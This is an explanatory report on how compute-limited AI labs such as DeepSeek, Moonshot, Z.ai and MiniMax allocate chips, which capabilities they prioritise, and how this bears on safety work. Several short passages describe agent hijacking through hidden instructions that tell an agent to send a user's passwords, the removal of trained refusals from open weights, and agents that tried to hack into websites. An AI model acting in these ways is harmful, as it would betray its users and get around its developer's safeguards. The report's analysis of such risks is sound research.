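# What compute-constrained AI developers specialize in, and what happens to safety work

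## The compute gap and the choices it forces

Compute is the computing power AI companies use to train, test and run their models, supplied by specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's. A few American developers have far more of it than anyone else. A compute-constrained developer competes near the frontier (the level of the most capable models at a given time) with only a small fraction of their compute. In 2026 the clearest cases are four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) and MiniMax. Mistral, in France, is the main European one.

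Companies with less compute than the leaders cannot do everything the leaders do, so they develop some capabilities and leave others weak or absent. Safety work, meaning whatever a developer does to keep its models from causing harm, needs some of the same chips, staff and time before a release, so a company may do all of it, part of it or none.

The answer matters well beyond the companies because many of their models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines or alter it, and nobody can recall it. Many of the newer models also work as agents, using tools to carry out multi-step tasks such as writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. A flaw in an agent can do damage without a person acting on its advice.

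### Where the chips go

Developers use some of their compute for research and development and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half and half.

The large training run that produces a released model is only the last step in research and development. Before it, a company tries ideas at small scale, repeats the promising ones at larger scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the share of research compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain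 and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from what is known about their models. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share going to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

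OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on compute as Z.ai and about 35 times as much as MiniMax. The gap was probably wider than this, because OpenAI's figure covers an earlier period and its spending was growing fast. Z.ai's figure leaves out the hardware it owns, which overstates its gap with OpenAI, although the company seems to rely mainly on rented capacity.

Experiments and other preparatory work take most of the budget at all three companies, and a company behind the frontier still has to pay for them. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about the common argument that such a company can see what worked for the leaders, skip most of the experiments and put its chips straight into training, because they have only three companies to compare and the error bars are wide. MiniMax's higher share in the last column is consistent with the argument, but much of the difference comes from one family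 of video models, Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's.

MiniMax had roughly $110 million and Z.ai roughly $190 million for research other than final training runs, while OpenAI had about $4.5 billion. Each company had to use this money to work out how to build every capability it wanted and to pay for any safety testing that needed chips.

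None of these breakdowns lists safety separately, and doing so would be hard because safety work is spread across all the other uses. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is part of training. Testing whether the model could help someone attack a power grid requires running it many times, often as an agent, on chips that could have been running experiments. A filter that screens users' requests adds to the compute needed for every answer. Research on how to control future models consists largely of experiments.

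A well-supplied company can rent more capacity to expand one of these uses without shrinking another, but at a constrained company, an hour of chip time spent on a safety test is an hour taken from a coding experiment or from paying users. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists what gets harder with less compute: running experiments, training bigger models and serving many users. Constrained companies get more out of each chip through cleverer engineering, but the article expresses doubt that this makes up for a tenfold disadvantage.

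### How large the gap is

The usual unit for comparing stocks of different chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it as a chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-center chip. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s.

By that measure, Epoch's median estimates of the compute each developer could use in December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 615,000 for SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX). Some of these estimates are imprecise. Google DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the lab and the rest of the company.

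There is only a combined figure for Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese share had been falling and was smaller than that of any of the biggest American cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total number of chips sold worldwide by then at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, which makes the Chinese share about 1 million, less than OpenAI alone was using.

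The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch cites an estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, far fewer than the millions needed to close the gap. The rented chips matter more here because MiniMax does all its research on rented capacity, so we can't learn much about its compute from a count of chips by owner. But a rougher comparison than Epoch's also suggests a large gap. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

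These estimates don't show how much of China's total compute DeepSeek or Moonshot can use. The spending figures are a better guide for MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two companies combined.

Chinese-made chips have not yet made up the shortfall. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch's count, which is based on rated speed. Epoch warns that real performance may differ. Yet Blablová and Rahman find in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reaches the same view based on the skills sought by six companies, which rely on Nvidia while trying out domestic alternatives.

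### Who counts as constrained

A company can have less compute than the leaders without being compute-constrained. xAI had the smallest stock of the five American developers, well under half of OpenAI's. But in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. It was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Because xAI could spare nearly a third as much compute as all companies in China owned combined, a lack of chips is a poor explanation for any work it leaves undone.

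Meta is a similar case. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and outside analysts thought around half of this ran the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. Meta can move chips between these systems and its AI lab, and late in 2025 it began to favor the lab. Both companies are useful comparisons because, if their safety work turns out to be thin, a shortage of compute can't explain it.

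Alibaba and ByteDance face the same American restrictions as the Chinese start-ups, but they have large cloud businesses and other income to draw on. Epoch mentions Mistral as one of the relatively compute-poor labs, but no American embargo stops a French company from buying Nvidia's chips, so its compute shortage is presumably due to a lack of money.

### Moonshot runs short

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. On some benchmarks it beat the best American models then on sale. Within days the company stopped taking new subscribers. In a July 19 statement quoted in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026), it said that "demand has pushed close to the limits of our current capacity." Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips. Many users also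 found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals.

The pause alone is weak evidence of a lasting shortage, because a rush after a successful launch can catch even a well-supplied company off guard. But the pause was not an isolated episode. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), a Chinese essay on Moonshot's troubles, recalls a 2024 dinner where one of the company's founders turned down business customers who were ready to pay, saying there was not enough compute.

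A new round of complaints from Moonshot's subscribers prompted the essay. On October 24, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and cut the price of using it through its programming interface from 20 to 13 yuan per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and from 100 to 68 yuan per million of output. But some subscribers on a fixed plan of 199 yuan a month came close to their limit after a few complex tasks. One developer ran 49 requests through two 699-yuan accounts and calculated that the old plan had allowed about 1.94 times as much use as the new one. That is one person's test, and the essay's author concedes that outsiders can't tell from such complaints how short of chips Moonshot is. A company can also tighten quotas to earn more.

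Agents make the compute shortage worse. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but a coding agent may read hundreds of files, call the model a hundred times and use millions of tokens to carry out a one-sentence instruction. Chinese use of AI models reached about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times the level of six months earlier. A better model draws more users to an independent lab, but serving them takes chips away from building the next model.

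Developers can partly get around a compute shortage by publishing their models' weights, which the Huxiu author considers one reason openness became so important to Chinese developers. Cloud companies around the world can then run a model on their own chips, so it reaches far more people than its developer could serve. The developer gives up some income. It also gives up control over safety, because any filter it runs on its own servers doesn't apply to copies hosted elsewhere.

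### The American chip rules

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In May, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS reminded exporters that selling advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company requires a licence even if the buyer is outside China.

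BIS treated renting differently, concluding in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network does not count as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, a data center in a third country could therefore legally let a Chinese company use chips that required a licence to ship to China. Chinese labs took advantage of this. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, Cornelißen (2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

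A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes most of that opening. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip capability, which Cornelißen translates as about 750 H100s. Data centers that pool their work over a network count as one. Those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

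Seven hundred and fifty chips is tiny compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. A lab could perhaps still serve some of its users from small, unconnected rented clusters. Training a model the size of K3 that way would be much harder, because a large training run needs many chips working closely together.

The reported effects are large but rest on anonymous sources. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A total loss is not certain, because licences are possible and the company has been looking elsewhere for compute. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes how the company approached data centers mainly about inference, but also asked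 about training clusters.

Z.ai is also behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blames part of the delay on American companies' success in blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, and says the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has tried to get more out of a smaller model, a typical response to a compute shortage. It released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

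It is hard to guess how slower releases would affect safety work. In principle, a longer gap between releases leaves more time for testing, but it also gives developers more to lose by holding back a finished model for another month.

### Five kinds of safety work

"Safety" covers kinds of work that have little to do with each other. A model can refuse to discuss Chinese politics and still write malware for anyone who asks, and a lab can guard its agents carefully without ever checking whether they would help a terrorist. A clear answer to whether constrained developers "do safety" therefore requires separating at least five kinds of work.

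- Compliance with content rules keeps a model's answers within what the law allows in the markets where it operates. For Chinese developers this includes rules on political speech.
- Safeguards against misuse are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as a request for working attack code. When a developer publishes weights, the trained refusals go along with them, but a user can train them away.
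- Security of agents against hijacking deals with attacks on the user. An agent reads web pages, emails and files as it works, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, for example to send the user's passwords somewhere. The developer has to teach the agent to ignore such text, or limit what it can do without approval.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It asks what the model is able to do for someone who has got past the safeguards, so a polite refusal does not count as a pass.
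- Long-term work includes alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems (including ones much more capable than today's) reliably do what people intend. It also includes safety frameworks, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, and governance, such as deciding who in the company has the power to stop a release.

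## What compute-constrained labs have chosen to build

The four Chinese labs started with different businesses. DeepSeek did research on efficient general models and made little effort to sell them. Moonshot built a chatbot that could read very long documents, Z.ai installed systems on its customers' own machines, and MiniMax ran companion and video apps. By late 2026 all four had made coding and agents a priority, but their models can do much more than that, and the labs have since added some capabilities they first left out.

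### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives most prominence to long context, the ability to take a large amount of text into account at once. V4 can take in a million tokens, and its new design needs much less computing power to do this than the previous model did. Long context matters for agents, which accumulate files, search results and notes as they work.

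After the initial training, DeepSeek trained separate copies of the model as specialists in fields including mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. The company also wrote its own tests for the main uses of its products, such as Chinese writing, web search, office work and coding.

DeepSeek's V4 model handles only text. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek put off training the model to generate other media mainly because it was short of compute and cash. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors a different reason for not working specifically on 3D and video generation, according to Li Na's *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (2026), a Chinese comparison of DeepSeek and Moonshot. He said the main path to human-level AI runs through step-by-step reasoning, agents and models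 that keep learning, and he considered 3D and video generation to be off that path.

A lab may leave out a feature because it lacks the compute or because it doesn't think the feature is worth building, and its later releases can help show which. In August, DeepSeek released an experimental model that could see images, according to its own release list. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) says September's V4.1-Flash has built-in visual understanding. In November, the company began offering speech recognition and synthesis to app developers. The release list still has no video generator. DeepSeek therefore seems to have postponed images and speech until it had enough compute for them, and to have stayed out of video by choice.

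On reasoning tests, V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concludes in its report that it trails the frontier by about three to six months. The gap felt larger to ChinaTalk's writers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes the figure as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead, and suggests the real gap may be widening.

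For a long time, DeepSeek also did little to turn its models into a business. Its R1 reasoning model made it world-famous in January 2025, but Liang kept the team on research. ChinaTalk argues that the company lost staff and its lead over Chinese rivals as a result. DeepSeek changed course in October 2026 and set up a product department. Li Na reports that Harness, DeepSeek's tool for building and running agents, had 1.54 million daily users by early November. The company has also raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15.7 billion) from investors led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. The money should end any shortage of cash, but it doesn't lift the American limits on which chips DeepSeek can buy.

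### Moonshot

Moonshot also started with long context. It launched its Kimi assistant in October 2023 for people who wanted to upload research papers or financial reports and ask questions about them. Flood Sung, a Moonshot researcher, said publicly in February 2025 that the team had found out early that long chains of thought worked. With this method, a model writes out pages of reasoning before it answers. Moonshot held the method back and put long context first because generating those pages takes time and compute.

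Moonshot had a promising result with long reasoning but set it aside because of what it would cost to run, and lost the lead it might have had. It made long reasoning a higher priority only after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Moonshot's own reasoning model, k1.5, came out on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 and got little attention.

Moonshot was spending heavily on advertising as well as chips. Its advertising bill passed 100 million yuan in some months of late 2024, according to one of Li Na's sources, and many of the users the company attracted left after collecting their free credits. R1's success with hardly any advertising led Moonshot to change its plans. At the end of 2025, founder Yang Zhilin told staff that Moonshot would focus on agents in 2026 and stop treating total users as a goal.

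Moonshot promoted October's K3.1 Pro mainly for making 3D scenes, a field Liang had ruled out for DeepSeek. Some developers soon objected that the more complex scenes depended on other companies' 3D generators. Moonshot then published a tutorial showing how the model works with outside tools such as Blender and Tripo. Operating such tools is a real agent skill, as Li Na points out, but it is different from generating 3D objects. It also lets a lab enter a new field cheaply, because someone else has paid to train the generator.

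### Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts that show where their revenue comes from. Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue by installing models at customers' sites, which public bodies prefer because their data stays in-house. In the first nine months of 2025, telecom companies, which in China are mostly state-owned, supplied 13.6% of this income and other public-sector clients another 29.4%, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*.

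The share of Z.ai's revenue from on-site systems fell from 84.8% in the first half of 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, while the share from selling access to its models over the internet rose to 86.5%. AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) attributes the growth to coding. Total revenue grew fivefold to 954 million yuan, or about $142 million.

MiniMax started with consumer apps. Its companion app, called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, had around 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 5.6 million for its video generator, Hailuo. But the average companion customer spent only $5 in that time, and MiniMax was already moving toward developers by then. It built its M2 model, released in late 2025, mainly for coding and agents, and charged $1.20 per million output tokens when Anthropic charged $15 for Claude Sonnet, according to The Information's *China’s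 Open-Source Models Challenge Anthropic in AI Coding*.

About 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumers, but in the first half of 2026, 63.4% came from model access and other services for businesses (Caixin, *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年*, 2026). Chief executive Yan Junjie told investors in August that text models were the top priority for compute and got about four times the training resources of video models (Yicai, *上半年收入超去年全年*, 2026). MiniMax is still developing video models, and released a new open-weight one, H3, in July.

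The shift in revenue is strong evidence of what customers want but weaker evidence of what the labs can afford, because investors were paying for much of the work. In the first half of 2026, both companies still spent more than twice their revenue on research.

### Mistral

Mistral's approach is closer to Z.ai's earlier one. The French company sells models that businesses and governments can run on their own servers, which appeals to European customers who don't want to depend on American cloud companies. It has also released models for programmers, including Codestral in 2024 and Devstral, a model for coding agents, in 2025. But coding is only one of its product lines. In 2025 it also released general-purpose models and models for speech and for reading scanned documents.

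### What the companies were hiring for

Job advertisements also suggest what a company's priorities are, because they have to describe the work to attract the right people. In June 2026, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) collected 1,604 postings from the four start-ups and two platform companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, for the Epoch AI study that found Chinese developers still relying on Nvidia. They recorded whether they found at least one relevant posting in each of eight areas.

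| Area | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax | Z.ai | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and coding agents | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play and companions | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image and video generation | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voice | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI for science | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
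| Robotics | None | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and wearables | None | None | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Cars | None | None | None | None | None | Yes |

Wu and colleagues conclude that start-ups focus on language models and the products built on them, while the platform companies expand into physical goods. They attribute this to the platforms' existing supply chains and greater freedom to make big research bets. The pattern holds at the extremes, with DeepSeek hiring in two of the eight areas and Alibaba in all of them. Z.ai fits less well because it had openings in six areas, one fewer than ByteDance, although its robotics entry rests on two postings in an exploratory research unit.

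An entry of "None" means only that the company wasn't advertising jobs in that area. MiniMax has "None" for coding, yet it had been selling a coding model for more than half a year. DeepSeek has "None" for voice but released speech functions five months later. DeepSeek had only 47 openings, so one advertisement could change its column.

Safety is not among the eight areas, and the study does not report whether any of the 1,604 postings concerned it. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether these companies were hiring safety staff.

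### What visitors heard

A group of American and British writers toured most of the leading Chinese labs in late April and early May 2026, and several published accounts. The accounts overlap heavily because the writers traveled together, and their hosts had an interest in making a good impression. But the accounts contain some of the few direct statements from lab staff about how their labs use chips and what the staff think of safety work.

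The labs described giving priority to experiments when allocating chips. Some told Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, that of every five chips, they gave three to research, one to a model's initial training and one to the training that follows. Others put research at about half. Xu's explanation, in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), is that a constrained lab has enough compute for very few large training runs, so it tests as much as it can beforehand to avoid wasting one. This agrees with the company accounts, in which final runs take only a small part of the research budget.

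The staff were young, and many were still students. The job postings Wu and colleagues studied also suggest a young workforce, since the Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at the American labs. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, found that few researchers had developed views on the long-term risks of AI. They saw their job as building the best model. Xu heard general agreement that AI should be safe, and a belief that the government could and should ensure this.

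China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* has the most specific remarks. Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and said they had so little compute that they had no great need to study the dangers of superintelligence. But engineers elsewhere had spent months on agent safety. One developer who trained agents said the main difficulty was keeping them from hacking into websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, borrowing ideas from METR, an American group that tests AI systems.

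The Moonshot remark is limited evidence. It came from a few employees in conversation, and a chip shortage is a convenient reason for not doing work one already considers overrated. China Chatbot reports the same habit of putting off problems at every lab on the tour, including those with plenty of compute. Engineers do have a commercial reason to fix an agent that breaks into websites, because that behavior makes it harder to sell.

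### Why coding attracts them

Coding suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Someone or something has to judge each attempt. Judging an essay or a piece of legal advice may take an expert, but a computer can often judge a program by running a set of tests and counting the passes. MiniMax's Yan named cybersecurity and chip design as possible next fields because the tasks are valuable and their results are also relatively easy to check.

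Automatic checking is especially useful to labs without much money for outside help. Lambert heard that data suppliers in China were generally of poor quality and that labs often preferred to build their own training tasks, with researchers doing part of the work. The method needs a lot of compute, though, because the model has to attempt long tasks repeatedly. Z.ai chose to devote a lot of compute to it. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (Li Jia, 2026) reports that the company gave GLM-5.3 the same design and size as GLM-5.2 but expanded the reinforcement learning, and that the company says the share of coding tasks completed from start to finish rose by more than 50%.

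Developers also pay for access to models and keep using them. Use of Z.ai's platform grew more than fortyfold between the start of 2026 and the end of August, even though its average price roughly doubled. But serving these customers is expensive. Z.ai's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in the first half of the year, mainly because of computing fees, and its gross margin on model access was 24.6%. A year earlier, when most of its revenue came from on-site systems, the company's overall gross margin was 50%.

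A third attraction is that a lab can use a good coding model itself. DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model. Fifty-two percent said yes, another 39% leaned that way, and fewer than 9% said no. Employees may overrate their own company's product, but DeepSeek also tested the model on 30 tasks from its engineers' real work. V4-Pro passed 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. Lambert found that same spring that all the Chinese developers he met mentioned building with Claude, although it is not officially available in China.

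A model that codes better can even ease the chip shortage a little. A Moonshot employee told Li Na that, within a week of K3's release, a developer outside the company had used it to write usable low-level code for controlling how a chip carries out a model's calculations. Improving such code lets a lab get more work out of the hardware it has.

All of this also applies to labs with more compute. Anthropic has far more chips than any of these companies, and it too built much of its business on a coding tool, Claude Code. Li Na observes that nearly every developer now works on coding and agents, and that a feature worth a launch event today may be standard a few months later. The Chinese labs may well have chosen coding for the same reasons as everyone else. The effect of scarce compute is clearer in the work they postponed to make room for coding.

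### Does "specialization" describe them?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 doesn't fit the view that compute-constrained labs make narrow, cheap models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that at its release, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, which tests tasks from many occupations, and second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on office work. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens at launch, the same price as Claude Sonnet when MiniMax was undercutting it.

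V4 is also a general model with an uneven profile. By DeepSeek's own measurements, it had a higher programming contest rating than GPT-5.4 (3,206 against 3,168), but it scored 38% on a very difficult set of mathematics problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61%. On a test of factual recall, V4 scored 58%, below Gemini's 76% but above Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both scored about 46%. One would expect a coding specialist, in the ordinary sense, to do badly on that test.

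The breadth comes from the first stage of training, in which V4-Pro processed 33 trillion tokens of varied text. A lab can't easily skip this stage and train on code alone, because real programming requires scattered knowledge of other subjects. A Chinese blogger quoted by ChinaTalk, who tried V4 on four software projects, found that a model without such knowledge could fail to fix even simple bugs. The lab does most of its deliberate specialization afterward, when it decides which skills to strengthen.

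These labs have narrowed in other ways. DeepSeek does without video, and three of the four start-ups were not hiring for robotics. The labs run fewer product lines than Alibaba or ByteDance and can attempt fewer large training runs than the American leaders. They also tend to add capabilities late. Moonshot returned to long reasoning after o1, DeepSeek added images four months after V4, and Z.ai plans to build image understanding into its next base model. "Specialization" reasonably describes the labs' products and the order in which they develop capabilities, but it is misleading as a description of what the models know.

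The difference affects how much safety work a lab has to do. Because DeepSeek has stayed out of video, it doesn't have to deal with faked footage from its own generator. But it had no job openings in AI for science in June, yet V4 answers 90% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. The best model in DeepSeek's comparison gets 94%. The test doesn't measure whether a model could help make a weapon, but V4's score shows that a lab can end up with a model strong in the sciences without making science a priority.

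The labs are deliberately building risky cybersecurity skills. DeepSeek promoted V4.1-Flash partly with its score on CyberGym, a test of how well agents can reproduce real software vulnerabilities. Caixin reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in August as strong in both coding and cybersecurity. The same skill helps programmers repair flaws and attackers exploit them, so a lab that concentrates on coding has more reason to test for dangerous hacking ability than one that sells companion apps.

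## How a small compute budget is stretched, and what that does to safety behaviour

A lab with few chips can stay near the frontier only by getting more out of each one. DeepSeek explains in unusual detail how it did this with V4, which combined a mixture-of-experts design, attention that needs less compute over long texts, low-precision arithmetic, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and distillation. The first three mainly affect how much compute a model needs for training and use. Reinforcement learning and distillation shape how the model behaves, so they have more influence on whether it refuses harmful requests.

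### Mixture-of-experts

A language model is a stack of layers that process text token by token. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 61 layers. In each layer, a router picks six of 384 experts to process each token, and one additional expert processes every token. As a result, the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token.

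This saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the chips have to hold them all. The chips also spend time passing tokens to one another. DeepSeek wrote software that overlaps this traffic with the calculations, and it reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that ordinary use of the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good version without the overlap. During training, the model's error kept jumping, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. It found two fixes but says it doesn't fully understand why they work.

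There is no obvious reason why dividing a model into experts should make it more or less likely to help with something harmful. The router picks experts by scores learned in training, and nobody designed it to screen requests. But the division indirectly reduces the compute other people need to train away a model's refusals. Someone who does this to a downloaded copy of V4-Pro also uses only 49 billion active parameters per token. They would still need a lot of memory, because the weights alone would take about 800 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which would fill ten H100s.

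### The cost of one training run

The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens, by a common rule of thumb. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameter afterward takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

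6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train on the same text, 33 times as many as V4-Pro. On 10,000 H100s that each sustain 400 trillion useful operations per second (an assumed rate, not one that DeepSeek reports), the V4-Pro run would take four weeks and the dense run two and a half years.

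The same rule allows a comparison with other DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the figures for V3, the base model for R1, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives those for September's smaller model.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
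| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4.1-Flash took less than half as much compute as V4-Pro. Before the later stages of training, it still came close to V4-Pro on most of DeepSeek's tests and beat it on some coding tests. It did worse on factual recall, scoring 42% against V4-Pro's 55%. A model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts.

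These estimates leave out a lot. The rule ignores the compute used by attention, and it covers only the first and largest stage of training, not the experiments before it or the reinforcement learning after it. It also leaves out failed runs. ChinaTalk relays a 36Kr report that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 while trying to adapt to different chips.

### Cheaper attention over long texts

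Attention lets a model use earlier text as it processes each new token. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model must also store a record of every earlier token in memory.

V4 shortens these records in two ways, mostly in alternating layers. One type of layer merges the records of every four tokens into one, then uses only the 1,024 merged records that appear most relevant. The other type merges the records of every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged records. In a text of a million tokens, the first type selects from about 250,000 merged records and the second uses about 7,800. Both types also keep full records of the latest 128 tokens. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for records.

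The compression reduces accuracy somewhat. V4's ability to find details in a text is steady up to about 128,000 tokens, then visibly declines, though it remains strong at a million. V4.1-Flash compresses further, and DeepSeek warns that the model may pick the wrong records in situations the company hasn't tested.

Long context could matter for safety when an agent works for hours. A user may tell it at the start never to delete files without asking, and by the end that instruction is one short passage among hundreds of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek's published long-context tests for V4 measure whether the model can find and use information, but not whether it still obeys an early rule. Reducing the compute needed for long context also lets agents read more web pages and emails, any of which may contain an attacker's instructions.

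### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32 bits, or in fewer bits with more rounding. A four-bit number can take at most 16 values. Fewer bits mean less memory and less data to move between chips, and on suitable hardware the calculations run faster.

DeepSeek stores most of V4's expert parameters in four bits. Rounding a model only after training can damage it, so DeepSeek used rounded parameters during the later stages of training. At each step, the software rounds the parameters to four bits, runs the model with the rounded values and applies the corrections to a 32-bit copy. Each group of 32 parameters shares a scale factor, which limits the error. On current chips, V4's mixed four-bit and eight-bit calculations have the same top speed as pure eight-bit ones, so for now the gain is mainly in memory.

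The four-bit format also helps DeepSeek cope with American chip restrictions. DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but a Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk points out that the format makes the model easier to run on Huawei's and other domestic chips. Even so, DeepSeek had to limit V4-Pro's service at launch because it was short of high-end compute.

Rounding changes almost every parameter slightly, so it could in principle alter a model's refusals as well as its other behaviour. DeepSeek's method reduces this risk because the model generates its training answers with the same rounded parameters that users will get. But if another company downloads the weights and compresses them further to save money, its version may behave differently from the one DeepSeek tested.

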